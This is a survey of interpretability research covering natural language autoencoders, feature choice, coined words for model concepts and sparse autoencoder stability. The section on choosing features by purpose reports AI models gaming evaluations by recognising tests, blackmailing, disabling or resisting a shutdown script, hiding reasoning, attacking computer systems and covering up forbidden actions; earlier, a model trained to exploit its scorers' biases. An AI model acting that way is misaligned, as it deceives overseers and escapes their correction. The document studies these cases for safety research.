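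The most systematic test is an auditing game. Researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit the known biases of the systems that score its answers, for instance by putting chocolate in recipes. An AI auditor then had to discover the motive behind these habits. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that auditors without access to the training data succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. Auditors who could search the right part of the training data did well without an NLA, and adding one did not help.

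The NLA in this game began as a copy of the model under audit, so its weights already contained traces of the documents describing the biases. An explanation that mentions the biases could therefore come from the verbalizer's weights rather than the activation. This matters little to an auditor, since either source reveals what the model has learned, but it makes the explanation less reliable evidence of what the model was representing at that moment.

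Explanations also contain false details. In the couplet example, one explanation quoted a line about "wearing my white jacket" that appears nowhere in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and that claims repeated at several neighbouring tokens were more reliable. The rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training. They advise reading explanations for themes and checking conclusions by other methods.

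### Identifying an activation without describing it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object to using reconstruction to test an explanation. The loss rewards text that lets the reconstructor recover the activation, even if the text is wrong about what the activation does. Suppose an NLA describes an activation as "words about long waits, which the model is using to lower the rating". The first half may be enough for the reconstructor to recover the activation. In that case, changing the second half to "which the model is using to guess the reviewer's age" might barely change the score.

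Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their objective doesn't enforce faithfulness. But they found that deleting a true claim from an explanation usually damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, which suggests that the reconstructor is somewhat sensitive to truth. Šekrst and Geld reply that all these claims were about the input text, so the test provides no evidence about claims about the model's reasoning. Deleting a false claim also did more damage if the claim was related to the text, as one would expect if the reconstructor responds to closeness in meaning rather than truth.

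The NLA team also says in its defence that it checks important findings independently, as it did with the Russian replies. Šekrst and Geld think this works for ordinary behaviour but fails for a model's hidden goals, where people most want the tool, because there are no known answers to check against. They are also unconvinced by the reward experiment, because adding the difference might work much like adding a sentence to the prompt saying that even numbers are penalised. In that case, the result wouldn't show that the original activation was a belief about rewards.

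This argument is right that a high FVE is no evidence for the second half of the sentence about long waits. But it doesn't show that such claims are usually wrong, and they can still be tested. Šekrst and Geld themselves suggest editing the claim and checking whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the score doesn't support the claim. If it does, researchers can add the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's activation and check whether the behaviour changes as the claim predicts.

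In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) applied the first of these steps to a publicly released NLA for Qwen-2.5-7B. He took 1,517 specific claims from its explanations, changed each to a false alternative, and measured the effect on the reconstruction. Only about 2% of the changes made a noticeable difference, although the explanations as a whole scored 0.84 on a scale from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect. Rewording an explanation did little harm, but masking its content words ruined the reconstruction. The score therefore seems to depend on an explanation's general meaning more than on its specific claims.

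The 2% is a lower bound. In a control where the activation did represent a topic, the test detected it only 28% of the time. If the test misses specific claims at the same rate, the true share would be roughly 7%, which is still very low.

Dingeto also trained small NLAs on artificial stories in which he knew every fact. In all five standard runs, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed a private code, with the verbalizer writing something false that the reconstructor relied on. A separately trained reconstructor mostly couldn't use the false wording. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such codes in their much larger NLAs by paraphrasing explanations and translating them into French, and found only small drops in FVE. So this kind of training can produce private codes, but there is little sign of them in the Claude NLAs so far.

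### Repeating the input

A readout can be accurate and still reveal nothing new about the model. For example, if the explanation is that a reviewer complained about a long wait, anyone could have learned that from the review. Li and colleagues examined this problem in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025), before NLAs existed. They use "privileged information" to mean knowledge of the target model that its input doesn't supply.

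A model that saw only the input text did as well as verbalizers, or better, on tests that earlier work had used to evaluate them, so success on those tests doesn't require access to activations. A stricter comparison uses one model to reconstruct the input from the activation and another to answer the questions from the reconstructed text. If this works as well as the verbalizer, the verbalizer may only be recovering the input and reasoning about it.

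The same concern applies to newer tools. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that a model with the full text would probably do well on the tests they used to track NLA training. A commenter on *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* used the Jacobian lens to detect whether a model had silently followed a hint. The lens scored 0.746 and a method based on word counts scored 0.690, a smaller gap than the minimum the commenter had set in advance.

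An NLA can't copy a whole training text into its explanation, because its explanations are under 500 tokens long and the training texts are longer. But a short explanation can still summarise the text.

Activations with no matching input provide better evidence. Blasi Núñez and colleagues added and subtracted the activations of single words, as in king − man + woman. The NLA's description of the result named the expected fourth word 80% to 87% of the time and almost never mentioned the subtracted word. They then took models that other researchers had trained to conceal a secret word, subtracted the original model's activations from the retrained model's on the same text, and gave the difference to the original model's NLA. For most of the models, the description revealed the secret word. The word wasn't in the text, and the verbalizer had never been trained on it, so the information must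 have come from the activations. This shows that NLAs can convey privileged information, though it remains unclear how much of an everyday explanation is privileged.

### Latent knowledge and longer training

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, look for knowledge that a model has but can't state. They gave Qwen3-8B blog posts, old books and English essays, and asked it for the blogger's age group, the book's period or the essayist's native language. They excluded documents that revealed the answer. Then they asked again, showing Qwen only an NLA's descriptions of a few of Qwen's own activations. For almost all of the 32 phrasings of the question, Qwen did better with the descriptions than with the documents.

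This is the opposite of Li and colleagues' result, and good evidence that a readout can be more useful than the text. Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model, did much better than Qwen from the documents alone, so the information was still in the text. Some of the improvement may also have come from the NLA's warm start, which used summaries by Claude Sonnet 4.6. These may have taught the verbalizer to draw inferences that Qwen itself does not.

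Bazzani and Mossing also tracked the scores during training. All of them rose sharply in the first 100 rounds. By round 500, the NLA was even better at reconstruction, but its descriptions revealed less about a book's period and about how Qwen solved mathematics problems than they had at round 100. Scores for the blogger's age and for whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer stayed about the same. The hint test depends on what the model would have done without the hint, and activations may contain little information about that.

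The declines fit Šekrst and Geld's argument. When the number of words is limited, training favors the information that helps reconstruction most, and a book's period may help less than a phrase quoted from it. Reconstruction and usefulness improve together at first, but later usefulness declines in some respects while reconstruction keeps improving. A rising FVE is therefore a poor guide to when training should stop.

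Giving the verbalizer activations from many layers made it better at finding concepts that the researchers had inserted early in the model. To reduce false details, Bazzani and Mossing added a short final training phase in which a judge model rewards true claims and penalises false ones, and this improved accuracy substantially. But when they used the judge throughout training, the verbalizer became vague. For example, the original NLA had placed a Korean language event at the wrong universities, while the supervised one described an academic event in a "likely university setting".

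### Where the choice of features goes

An NLA has no list of features, but people still influence what its explanations mention, first through the warm start. For the warm-start summaries, Claude is prompted to describe the four or five features of a text that matter most for predicting what comes next. The prompt lists kinds of feature to consider, including grammar, tone, genre, logical connections and repeated patterns, and requires the last feature to describe how the text ends. For the restaurant review, such a summary might say that an informal review has turned from praise to complaint and will probably say more about the wait. This helps to predict the next sentence but may leave out things that affect the star rating, such as how much weight the model gives to food.

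Reinforcement learning can change what the verbalizer mentions, but the format of the summaries remains, and the penalty on drifting pushes the verbalizer towards its original habits. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the summaries introduce unknown biases, which they did not study closely. The choice of layer also matters. In the auditing game, an NLA trained on a later layer mentioned particular habits of the model but not the motive behind them.

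A judge then decides what the explanations count as evidence for. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wanted to know how often Opus 4.6 suspects, without saying so, that it is being tested. They took explanations at 50 random tokens of each response and had a model grade them. The grader counts a mention of a question in the style of GPQA, a science benchmark, as awareness of a test, but not a mention of an Indian chemistry exam. People who label restaurant reviews face similar borderline cases when they define "service".

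A response counts as showing awareness if any of its 50 explanations does. Using this rule, Anthropic reports signs of awareness on 26% of problems in a popular coding benchmark and in under 1% of ordinary conversations. The grader agreed with two researchers on 97% of 186 explanations, so it applies their definition well. A different definition, or a rule requiring two explanations, would give different percentages. The researchers recommend using the figures only to compare conditions. For example, when they made test prompts more realistic, the measured awareness fell or stayed the same.

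The auditing game also depended on a grader. An earlier version of the grader gave too little credit to auditors who found the motive in the model's internals instead of its training data, so the researchers added a rule to credit that evidence. The change seems reasonable, but it affects which tools appear to succeed.

A more serious limitation is that Bazzani and Mossing's judge for false details is instructed to neither reward nor penalize claims about the model's inner state. It can check only claims about the text. The repair therefore makes explanations more accurate about things a reader could look up, but does not directly reward accuracy in the claims that only the NLA can supply.

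Dingeto's repair can be used to check some of these claims, but it needs a list of content that the researcher chooses before training the target model. In one version, the list was 64 words. During training, Dingeto adds small classifiers that push the model to keep the chosen content easy to read from its activations. A separate probe can then check what the verbalizer writes about that content. On a small language model, a probe's scores ranked a true claim above a false one 96% of the time, compared with 82% without the extra training.

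## Choosing features by purpose, and coining words where none exist

Researchers can look for features using annotators, SAEs, neurons and generated descriptions. Some doubt that any of these sources contains a finished list. They may choose features to suit their question, or argue that ordinary words don't fit what models represent and that people should coin new ones.

### Letting the question decide

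An auditor checking a model that rates restaurants might sort the reviews into four groups by whether the food and the service were good or bad. If the model's activations and ratings are similar within each group and clearly different between groups, a few tests per group are enough. For this purpose, the auditor doesn't need to know whether the model has one variable for food and another for service or, as in the example of the eggs and cubes, only distinguishes four kinds of case.

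The choice between these descriptions matters when a new kind of review turns up. A review of a takeaway meal may not mention service at all, so it fits none of the four groups. If the model uses separate variables for food and service, a description in those terms predicts that the food will decide the rating. Critics of SAEs similarly warn that descriptions which divide texts differently from the model will probably fail on unfamiliar texts. This is a good reason to look for the model's own variables when the aim is to predict behaviour in new situations. This reason matters much less to an auditor who has to cover a known range of reviews.

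The right feature for studying memorised facts, such as birth dates, depends on the question. Explaining why a model gets one actor's date wrong requires a feature for that date, while explaining why it invents dates for obscure people requires a more general feature, such as whether the model recognises a name.

A purpose narrows the choice of features, but experiments can still show that a choice is wrong. For example, swapping the two halves of the soup review might show this.

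### Starting from present problems

Google DeepMind's interpretability team used to aim to fully reverse engineer neural networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) explains why the team largely gave this up to work on specific safety problems. The team now starts with a long-term goal, such as stopping future models from behaving differently during tests. It then picks a measurable task on a current model as a proxy for that goal, and tries the simplest methods first.

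The main example comes from Anthropic. When it tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour, the rate had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action in order to pass. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic used a single pair of contrasting prompts to make a direction for awareness of being tested. When they subtracted this direction from the model's activations, the rate rose to roughly 8%.

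This audit aimed to find out how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, so the auditors needed only one feature. But naming the feature didn't establish exactly what the direction represented. Google DeepMind says such a direction might track awareness of fictional scenarios instead of tests. It might also include something related to misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it could have caused some of the 8%. The team doesn't believe this happened, but considers it important to check.

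Lindsey's team also found several directions that stopped the model from mentioning tests but didn't make it more likely to blackmail. They needed evidence, separate from the blackmail rate, that a direction represented awareness of being tested. The audit was supposed to measure how often the model misbehaves, so they could not choose whichever direction produced the most blackmail.

Some research questions lead to features that can be studied without looking inside the model. Google DeepMind's team gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of mathematics problems and told it that requesting the next problem would cause it to be shut down. Gemini sometimes disabled the shutdown script, and the team wanted to know whether this was misaligned behaviour or had a harmless explanation. Gemini's written reasoning suggested that it was confused by two conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to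 allow the shutdown. When the prompt said that shutdown took absolute precedence, Gemini always complied. The relevant feature was the conflict between the instructions, which the team could test by rewording the prompt. The explanation may not cover other models, since some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer prompt.

Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team has also changed its priorities. Its main aim used to be to fully understand how models work by breaking them into interpretable components, but over the past year it has moved towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

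One reason is that models now do more of their reasoning without writing it down. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Another is that Claude and other systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Anthropic wants to know what a model was "thinking" when it did these things and what in its situation led to them. Someone investigating a cover-up might therefore look for features that a general list might leave out, such as recognising that an action is forbidden or expecting someone to check the logs.

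### What nobody thought to ask

Choosing features by purpose works only for problems that somebody has already thought of. A reader commenting on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objects that important discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity. The reader argues that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world before inventing them.

The history of test awareness only partly supports this objection. Researchers had discussed it for years before they saw clear cases in 2025, so they knew roughly what to look for. Other features turned up without anyone looking for them. Researchers using SAEs to study made-up answers came across latents active on the names of people or things the model could recall facts about. By changing these latents, they could make the model say "I don't know" to easy questions, or make up an answer when it would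 otherwise have said it didn't know.

Google DeepMind uses this example to show that curiosity and practical tasks can work together. Its researchers can explore freely for a limited time, ideally about two weeks, which they may extend once. They then have to show that what they found makes a difference to some task. Researchers therefore use the purpose to decide which discoveries to keep, but they don't have to let it guide the search. This seems a good answer to the objection if the time limit isn't too short.

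The work that led to *The Assistant Axis* would not have fit into two weeks. The team started with the vague question of what the assistant character is, and tried things for a month or two before finding the main dimension along which roles vary. Google DeepMind concedes that the project might have failed if the team had looked for a practical task from the start. It thinks Lindsey's group, which led the project, can follow looser rules because it gets early access to new models and is good at judging which leads to pursue. Most researchers lack that access, but a discovery that takes Lindsey's group two months will take them at least as long.

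A second reply in the comments is that most progress comes from small improvements. That may be true, but it doesn't help anyone find the features that choosing by purpose leaves out. Methods that start without a question are more useful for finding them. For example, the natural language autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues led the team to faulty training data that no one had asked about.

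### The case for new words

People can only ask about features they can refer to. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) start from the premise that people and models divide the world into different concepts. Some concepts belong only to people, some belong only to models, and even those that seem shared probably differ on close inspection. They therefore propose coining new words (neologisms) for human concepts that people want to teach to models and for model concepts that people want to learn.

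A familiar name can hide differences between a model's concept and the human one. In 2017, OpenAI reported a "sentiment neuron", whose output matched the sentiment of film reviews fairly well. The name leads readers to assume that the neuron responds to sarcasm or faint praise as a person would. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim would give the neuron's concept a new name, such as "sentiment-M", to remind people that its boundaries are still unknown.

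New words would also help people describe models at a useful level of detail. A word for the exact position of every chair around one table would almost never be useful, while "thing" applies to everything and so conveys very little. Words that survive in a language tend to fall between these extremes, and the researchers proposing new words for model concepts hope those words will too. People could also combine the new words with old ones, as they combine "house" with other words to make "houseboat" and "courthouse".

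One objection to coining words is that a long description in existing words can serve the same purpose. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim accept that such a description may be possible for any concept, but reply that a long one is awkward to use and hard to combine with other words. This is a reasonable argument that new words are convenient. It doesn't support the claim in the paper's title that people can't understand AI without them, because if a paragraph can explain a concept, a new word only abbreviates that explanation.

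Some concepts may be harder to put into words. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in a game where its 37th move surprised experts, and people still don't understand the general idea behind the move. The paper also rejects the idea that models will simply become more like people as they get larger. Models that outperform people may use more concepts that people lack.

### Chess concepts taken from AlphaZero

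The best evidence that people can learn such concepts comes from chess. Earlier researchers had looked inside chess programs for ideas that players already had, such as king safety. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim report that Schut and colleagues (2023) instead searched AlphaZero, a program that plays better than any person, for concepts that were new to human players but still teachable. Schut's team developed procedures for finding the concepts and for teaching them to grandmasters, and the four grandmasters who took part learned them.

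All four had won a world championship in classical, blitz or women's classical chess. The researchers chose such strong players because a learner has to be close enough to a new concept to grasp it. The study shows that a concept can be new to people and still within their reach, but results from only four champions don't show how much an ordinary player would learn. The teaching is also unusually easy to check in chess, because a player who has understood the concept should find AlphaZero's moves in new positions, whereas most language tasks have no single best answer to compare with.

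The result also doesn't show that learners need a new word, because a player could learn to recognise a pattern from examples without a name for it. A name would, however, make the pattern easier to discuss with other players.

### Teaching a model a new word

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) add one new token to a model's vocabulary in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*. They train only the token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it before the first layer.

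To teach the model a word for one-sentence answers, the researchers add "Give me a ___ answer" to a question, with the new word in the blank, and pair it with a one-sentence answer. In the simplest version, training adjusts the embedding e to minimise

loss = −log p(answer | question, e)

averaged over many examples. If the model gives an answer a probability of 0.01 at first and 0.2 after training, the loss on that example falls from 4.6 to 1.6. The team got better results from a loss that also compares each answer with one of the model's ordinary answers. It makes the desired answer more likely both in absolute terms and relative to the ordinary one.

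They used 2,100 examples per word to teach Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open model, seven words, then tested each word on 100 new questions. The score is the share of the gap between the model's normal answers and the training answers that the word closes:

score = (result with the word − normal result) / (training result − normal result)

Gemma normally wrote 42.9 sentences per answer, compared with 1.2 in the training answers. With the new word, it wrote about two on average, closing 98% of the gap.

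The team also asked Gemma what each word meant, replaced the word with Gemma's reply, and measured the effect in the same way. They call this plug-in evaluation. It gave these scores for the new words, for Gemma's longer descriptions of them, and for the best single-word synonym that Gemma suggested:

| Feature of the training answers | New word | Gemma's description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
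| Long | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

Gemma's descriptions of the words work surprisingly well, given that its training examples contained none. The word for frequent use of "like" is an exception. Gemma followed the word almost perfectly, but its description produced only about a third of the effect, so a model can evidently learn to use a word without being able to explain it.

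Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues also taught Gemma words for five more complex concepts, such as one involving islands. A model using that word might answer a question about how to get promoted by talking about being cut off from the mainland. A judge model gave each answer 0 to 2 points for expressing the concept, for fluency and for following the instruction, and combined the three into a score that is zero if any of them is zero. The new words averaged between 1.54 and 1.91, compared with 1.72 to 1.92 for written descriptions of the same concepts and 0.4 or less for prompts without the concept. The words worked about as well as plain English for most of the concepts, but clearly less well for one about payments.

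These results show that a model can learn a word for something people already understand. All seven features in the table have ordinary English names, so the results don't show that people need new words. It is also unclear how much the words reveal about the model. A researcher chooses the examples, and training finds an embedding that produces similar answers, whether or not the model already had a single feature for what the examples have in common. Communication also goes only one way, because the researchers let the model read the new word but not write it.

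### Whether both sides mean the same thing

Gemma suggested "lack" as a synonym for the word coined for one-sentence answers. A person asked for "a lack answer" would probably be puzzled, but the phrase cut Gemma's answers from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8, which is 65% of the way to one sentence. It also cut the median answer from a different model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym.

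A word can pass plug-in evaluation, and even work on a second model, without meaning the same thing to a person, because the test compares how two phrases affect a model and doesn't require a person to understand either one.

The model may also treat "brief" and "one sentence" differently. When the team asked Gemma for a "lack" recipe for tiramisu, it listed mascarpone, coffee and ladyfingers as separate one-word sentences. The answer was brief, but it wasn't one sentence. Counting sentences would not reveal this difference if the answers in the test were usually both.

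The word for wrong answers has a similar problem. One of Gemma's descriptions of it mentions truncated sentences, missing words and random characters, which suggests gibberish, but the training examples were deliberately incorrect answers. Gibberish would also get a high score for wrongness, so a high score doesn't show which of the two the word means. The 127% in the table is another reason for caution, because a description with a stronger effect than the word can't be exactly equivalent to it.

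A better test would treat the person and the model as two annotators applying the same definition. The person would first study examples of answers with and without the new word. Both would then judge new answers, including near misses such as one very long sentence or five very short ones. To get the model's judgments, the researcher could check whether adding the new word to the prompt makes each answer more or less probable. Cohen's kappa would measure how much their judgments agree, and the disagreements would show where their meanings differ. The test could miss differences in cases it doesn't include, but so could any finite test of whether two people mean the same thing by a word.

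The test would be most informative for concepts that have no ordinary name. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim trained one word to mean answers that a model itself rates as good. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues trained another to mean answers to which a stronger Gemini model assigns a higher probability. Gemma couldn't reliably learn this second concept from a few examples in the prompt. Researchers can use Gemini's probabilities to check whether Gemma has learned the word. They could test whether a person has learned it by showing them pairs of new answers and asking which one Gemini would assign a higher probability.

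## Whether a model has one correct set of features

If a language model has one correct set of features, then annotators' lists, SAE latents and coined words are all attempts to describe that set, and some are more accurate than others. If it doesn't, researchers partly choose the features, and two careful people can produce different lists without either making a mistake.

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) calls a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no feature splits into simpler ones). Most of the evidence on whether models have such a set comes from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), because researchers can retrain an SAE with a small change and check whether it learns the same latents. These experiments test the SAE directly and the language model only indirectly.

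### Training the same dictionary twice

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on the same activations from the small model Pythia-160M, in the same order, and changed only the random initial weights. They then paired each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other, choosing the pairs to maximize overall similarity. They measured similarity by cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. A latent counted as shared if matching by encoder direction and by decoder direction both gave it the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7.

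Only 42% of the roughly 33,000 latents were shared. For Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary of 131,000 latents, 30% were shared. Even these percentages depend on a generous threshold, under which directions about 45 degrees apart still count as shared.

Training more SAEs reduced the share of unmatched latents slowly. With nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in any one of them had no counterpart in the other eight. Some of these latents were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. The second SAE had no latent for those citations, and its closest match responded to fragments of longer words.

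Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found less discouraging results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and counted how often each latent reappeared, using a looser matching rule that compares only decoder directions. About half of the latents were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other runs, and about a tenth were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. Deleting unstable latents damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than deleting a quarter as many stable ones. Descriptions of unstable latents were mostly about parts of words, capital letters and punctuation.

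Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable latents of different SAEs lie in much the same lower-dimensional region. This can happen when a model stores several features in one plane. Many pairs of directions can serve as axes for that plane, so two SAEs may pick different axes and still describe the same plane. The researchers then built artificial activations from 100 known features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the features placed in one plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run, but latents for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Since those 20 features were as real as the rest, a latent that fails to reappear can still reflect something in the model, but a researcher can't treat the individual latent as the model's own unit.

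### Changing the size of the dictionary

Leask and colleagues compared SAEs for GPT-2 with between 768 and 98,304 latents. They added latents from larger SAEs to smaller ones. If the reconstruction improved, the latent carried information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it got worse, the latent duplicated information that the smaller SAE already represented. They found that small SAEs are incomplete. For example, 657 of the latents in the SAE with 1,536 had no close match in the SAE with 768, including one for the phrase "make sure".

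Large dictionaries tend to combine features instead, as in the eggs and cubes example. To look for combinations, the team trained a second SAE on the 49,152 directions of the first. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into parts for science, famous people, astronomy, German things, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of a latent's parts, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

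This is good evidence that many latents have recognisable parts, but weaker evidence that they consist only of those parts, because the parts accounted for only 55% of the variation among the directions. Some of the remaining variation could be specific to Einstein. Leask and colleagues conclude that researchers should try several sizes and keep the one that suits their task, and leave open whether canonical features exist.

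### How sparsity can hide a feature

Suppose every review that mentions slow service is a complaint, but many complaints are about other things. The model represents "complaint" with the direction (1, 0) and "slow service" with (0, 1). An SAE could learn those two directions, or it could keep the first and replace the second with a merged direction, (0.71, 0.71).

| Review | Activation | Separate latents | With the merged latent |
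|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint about cold soup | (1, 0) | complaint = 1 | complaint = 1 |
| Complaint about slow service | (1, 1) | complaint = 1, slow service = 1 | merged latent = 1.41 |

Both versions reconstruct both activations exactly. On the second review, the separate latents' values add up to 2, while the merged latent's value is 1.41, so the merged version has a lower sparsity penalty. A limit on the number of active latents also favours the merged version, because it uses one latent on that review instead of two. In the merged version, the "complaint" latent is inactive on every review about slow service. Someone who named it from its strongest examples and used it to count complaints would miss all of those reviews.

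In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this problem feature absorption and found it in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones. In an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, one latent seemed to detect tokens that start with S, but it was inactive on "short". A latent for the word "short" was active instead, and its direction included a small component of "starts with S". Deleting that latent made the model much worse at naming the word's first letter. When the team first removed the "starts with S" component from the latent's direction, deleting the latent had no significant effect, so the model was relying on that component.

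Feature splitting is less harmful. One SAE had separate latents for capital L and lowercase l, but a researcher who finds both still has the whole feature. Deciding when a feature has split requires a cut-off. Under a common rule, used in *Tree SAE* (2026), an extra latent counts as part of a split if it raises a detector's F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) by more than 0.03.

Absorption, which is sometimes cited as evidence against a correct set of features, can occur even when such a set exists. Chanin and colleagues reproduced it with four artificial features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one occurred only alongside another, the SAE merged them, although the true features hadn't changed. Dorrell (*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, 2026) shows mathematically that in an optimal dictionary of the standard kind, no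 latent is active only when another one is. Such a dictionary therefore can't contain both "complaint" and "slow service" in their natural form, so their absence from an SAE is no evidence that the model lacks either one.

### The wrong number of active latents

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, argue that there is a correct number of latents for an SAE to have active per token, which depends on how many features the model has active. They made artificial activations from 50 known features, of which 11 were active on average. An SAE with 11 active latents learned all 50 features, while one with only five active latents learned mixtures of features that tend to occur together.

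With five active latents, the trained SAE had an average squared reconstruction error of 2.73, while a dictionary of the true features had 4.88. A researcher who chose between them by reconstruction error, the usual measure, would have wrongly chosen the SAE's mixtures.

In Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, SAEs were best at detecting labelled properties of text with about 200 active latents, and many public SAEs have fewer than 100. Some of the evidence against uniqueness might therefore come from SAEs with too few active latents. But in the GPT-2 experiments, raising the number from 32 to 80 made dictionaries less consistent between runs, with the share of unstable latents rising from 5% to 12%. Paulo and Belrose saw the same trend. The older design with a penalty had almost no unstable latents, but it reconstructed activations less well. Agreement between runs doesn't show that the latents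 are correct, because an SAE can presumably absorb the same feature in the same way on every run.

### Tests where the answer is known

Researchers can use board games to check the features they find in trained models. Li and colleagues (2022), cited by Leask and colleagues, found that a model trained to predict moves in the board game Othello represents the state of the board. The moves determine that state, so a researcher can check whether a latent is active exactly when a given square has a black disc. But the rules of the game don't determine which variables the model should use. It could represent each disc as black or white, or as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, and anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert one description into the other. An SAE that has no latent for a black disc on a given square may therefore have one for a disc belonging to the player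 about to move.

With synthetic data, researchers choose the features themselves. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) fixed 256 directions in a 64-dimensional space and made each activation by adding up a few of them, usually eight or fewer. In some settings, certain features occurred only alongside a partner feature. Plascencia trained 200 SAEs, 20 in each of ten settings. An SAE counted as recovering all the features only if each true feature had its own latent, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 between the two.

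None of the 200 sparse autoencoders (SAEs) achieved full recovery. Only 215 of the 51,200 possible matches between a feature and a latent (0.42%) met the standard, and no SAE merged a pair of features in the way theory predicts. The SAEs reconstructed the activations almost perfectly, but their codes were 10 to 28 times denser than the true ones. Doubling the training time in one setting changed almost nothing. Another 3,300 SAEs, trained with a more common procedure across all 165 planned settings, also failed to achieve full recovery, although a third had too few latents to do so.

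How bad this result looks depends heavily on the standard for a match. In the best of the ten settings, the median true feature had a latent with a cosine similarity to it of about 0.73, so at least half of the features in a typical run would have had a match under the 0.7 threshold common in work on real models.

The result also seems to depend on the type of SAE. Gerasimov and colleagues used SAEs with a fixed number of active latents and recovered 80 of their 100 features from a similarly crowded space. Plascencia tested only the original design, which has a penalty instead of a fixed limit. The two experiments also differ in other ways, such as whether feature strength varies. Crowding alone therefore doesn't explain the failure, but near-perfect reconstruction doesn't prove that an SAE has found the right features.

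### A human list as the standard

*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) compared SAE latents with features that people had specified. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", where the answer is "Mary". Earlier work on how GPT-2 does this suggested three attributes: the name that appears once, the name that appears twice, and which of them comes first.

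The team made a direction for each value of each attribute by averaging:

direction for "Mary" = (mean activation over prompts where the answer is Mary) − (mean activation over all prompts)

To change the answer from Mary to Anna, they subtracted the direction for Mary and added the one for Anna. They then compared the model's predicted word with the one it predicted using activations copied from a prompt that had the new value. The predictions matched more than 80% of the time across the attributes and parts of the model they tested.

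Latents from SAEs trained on these sentences could be used to change the order of the names and, to a small extent, the answer, but this took more latents. SAEs trained on general text often needed 32 or more. In one part of the model, where the other name had a slightly larger effect on the activations, the SAEs tended to learn few latents for the repeated name. They learned more when the researchers shrank the other name's effect. The SAEs spread the order of the names, which has only two possible values, over ten or more latents with no clear meaning.

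These results show that the SAEs handled the chosen attributes badly, but not that the model itself uses those attributes. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that many other descriptions of the sentences might fit equally well, so their test may judge SAEs unfairly. They also didn't tune their SAEs thoroughly. The practical finding has held up, since Chanin and Garriga-Alonso cite two studies from 2025 in which SAEs again did worse than methods trained on labels. Poor sparsity settings may partly explain why SAEs did worse.

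### Making dictionaries agree

Some researchers have tried to reduce the instability by training SAEs to learn more similar features across runs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from several runs, removed near-duplicates, kept those that reappeared most often, and trained the resulting dictionary briefly. It reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary SAE. Other teams have tied latents to typical examples in the data, or trained SAEs on text that the language model generated.

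Such methods are useful to anyone who wants to reuse a list of latents. They are weaker evidence for one correct set of features, because the agreement may come from the procedure. For example, Paulo and Belrose note that another team matched latents between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2 using SAEs that Google DeepMind had all started from the same random seed.

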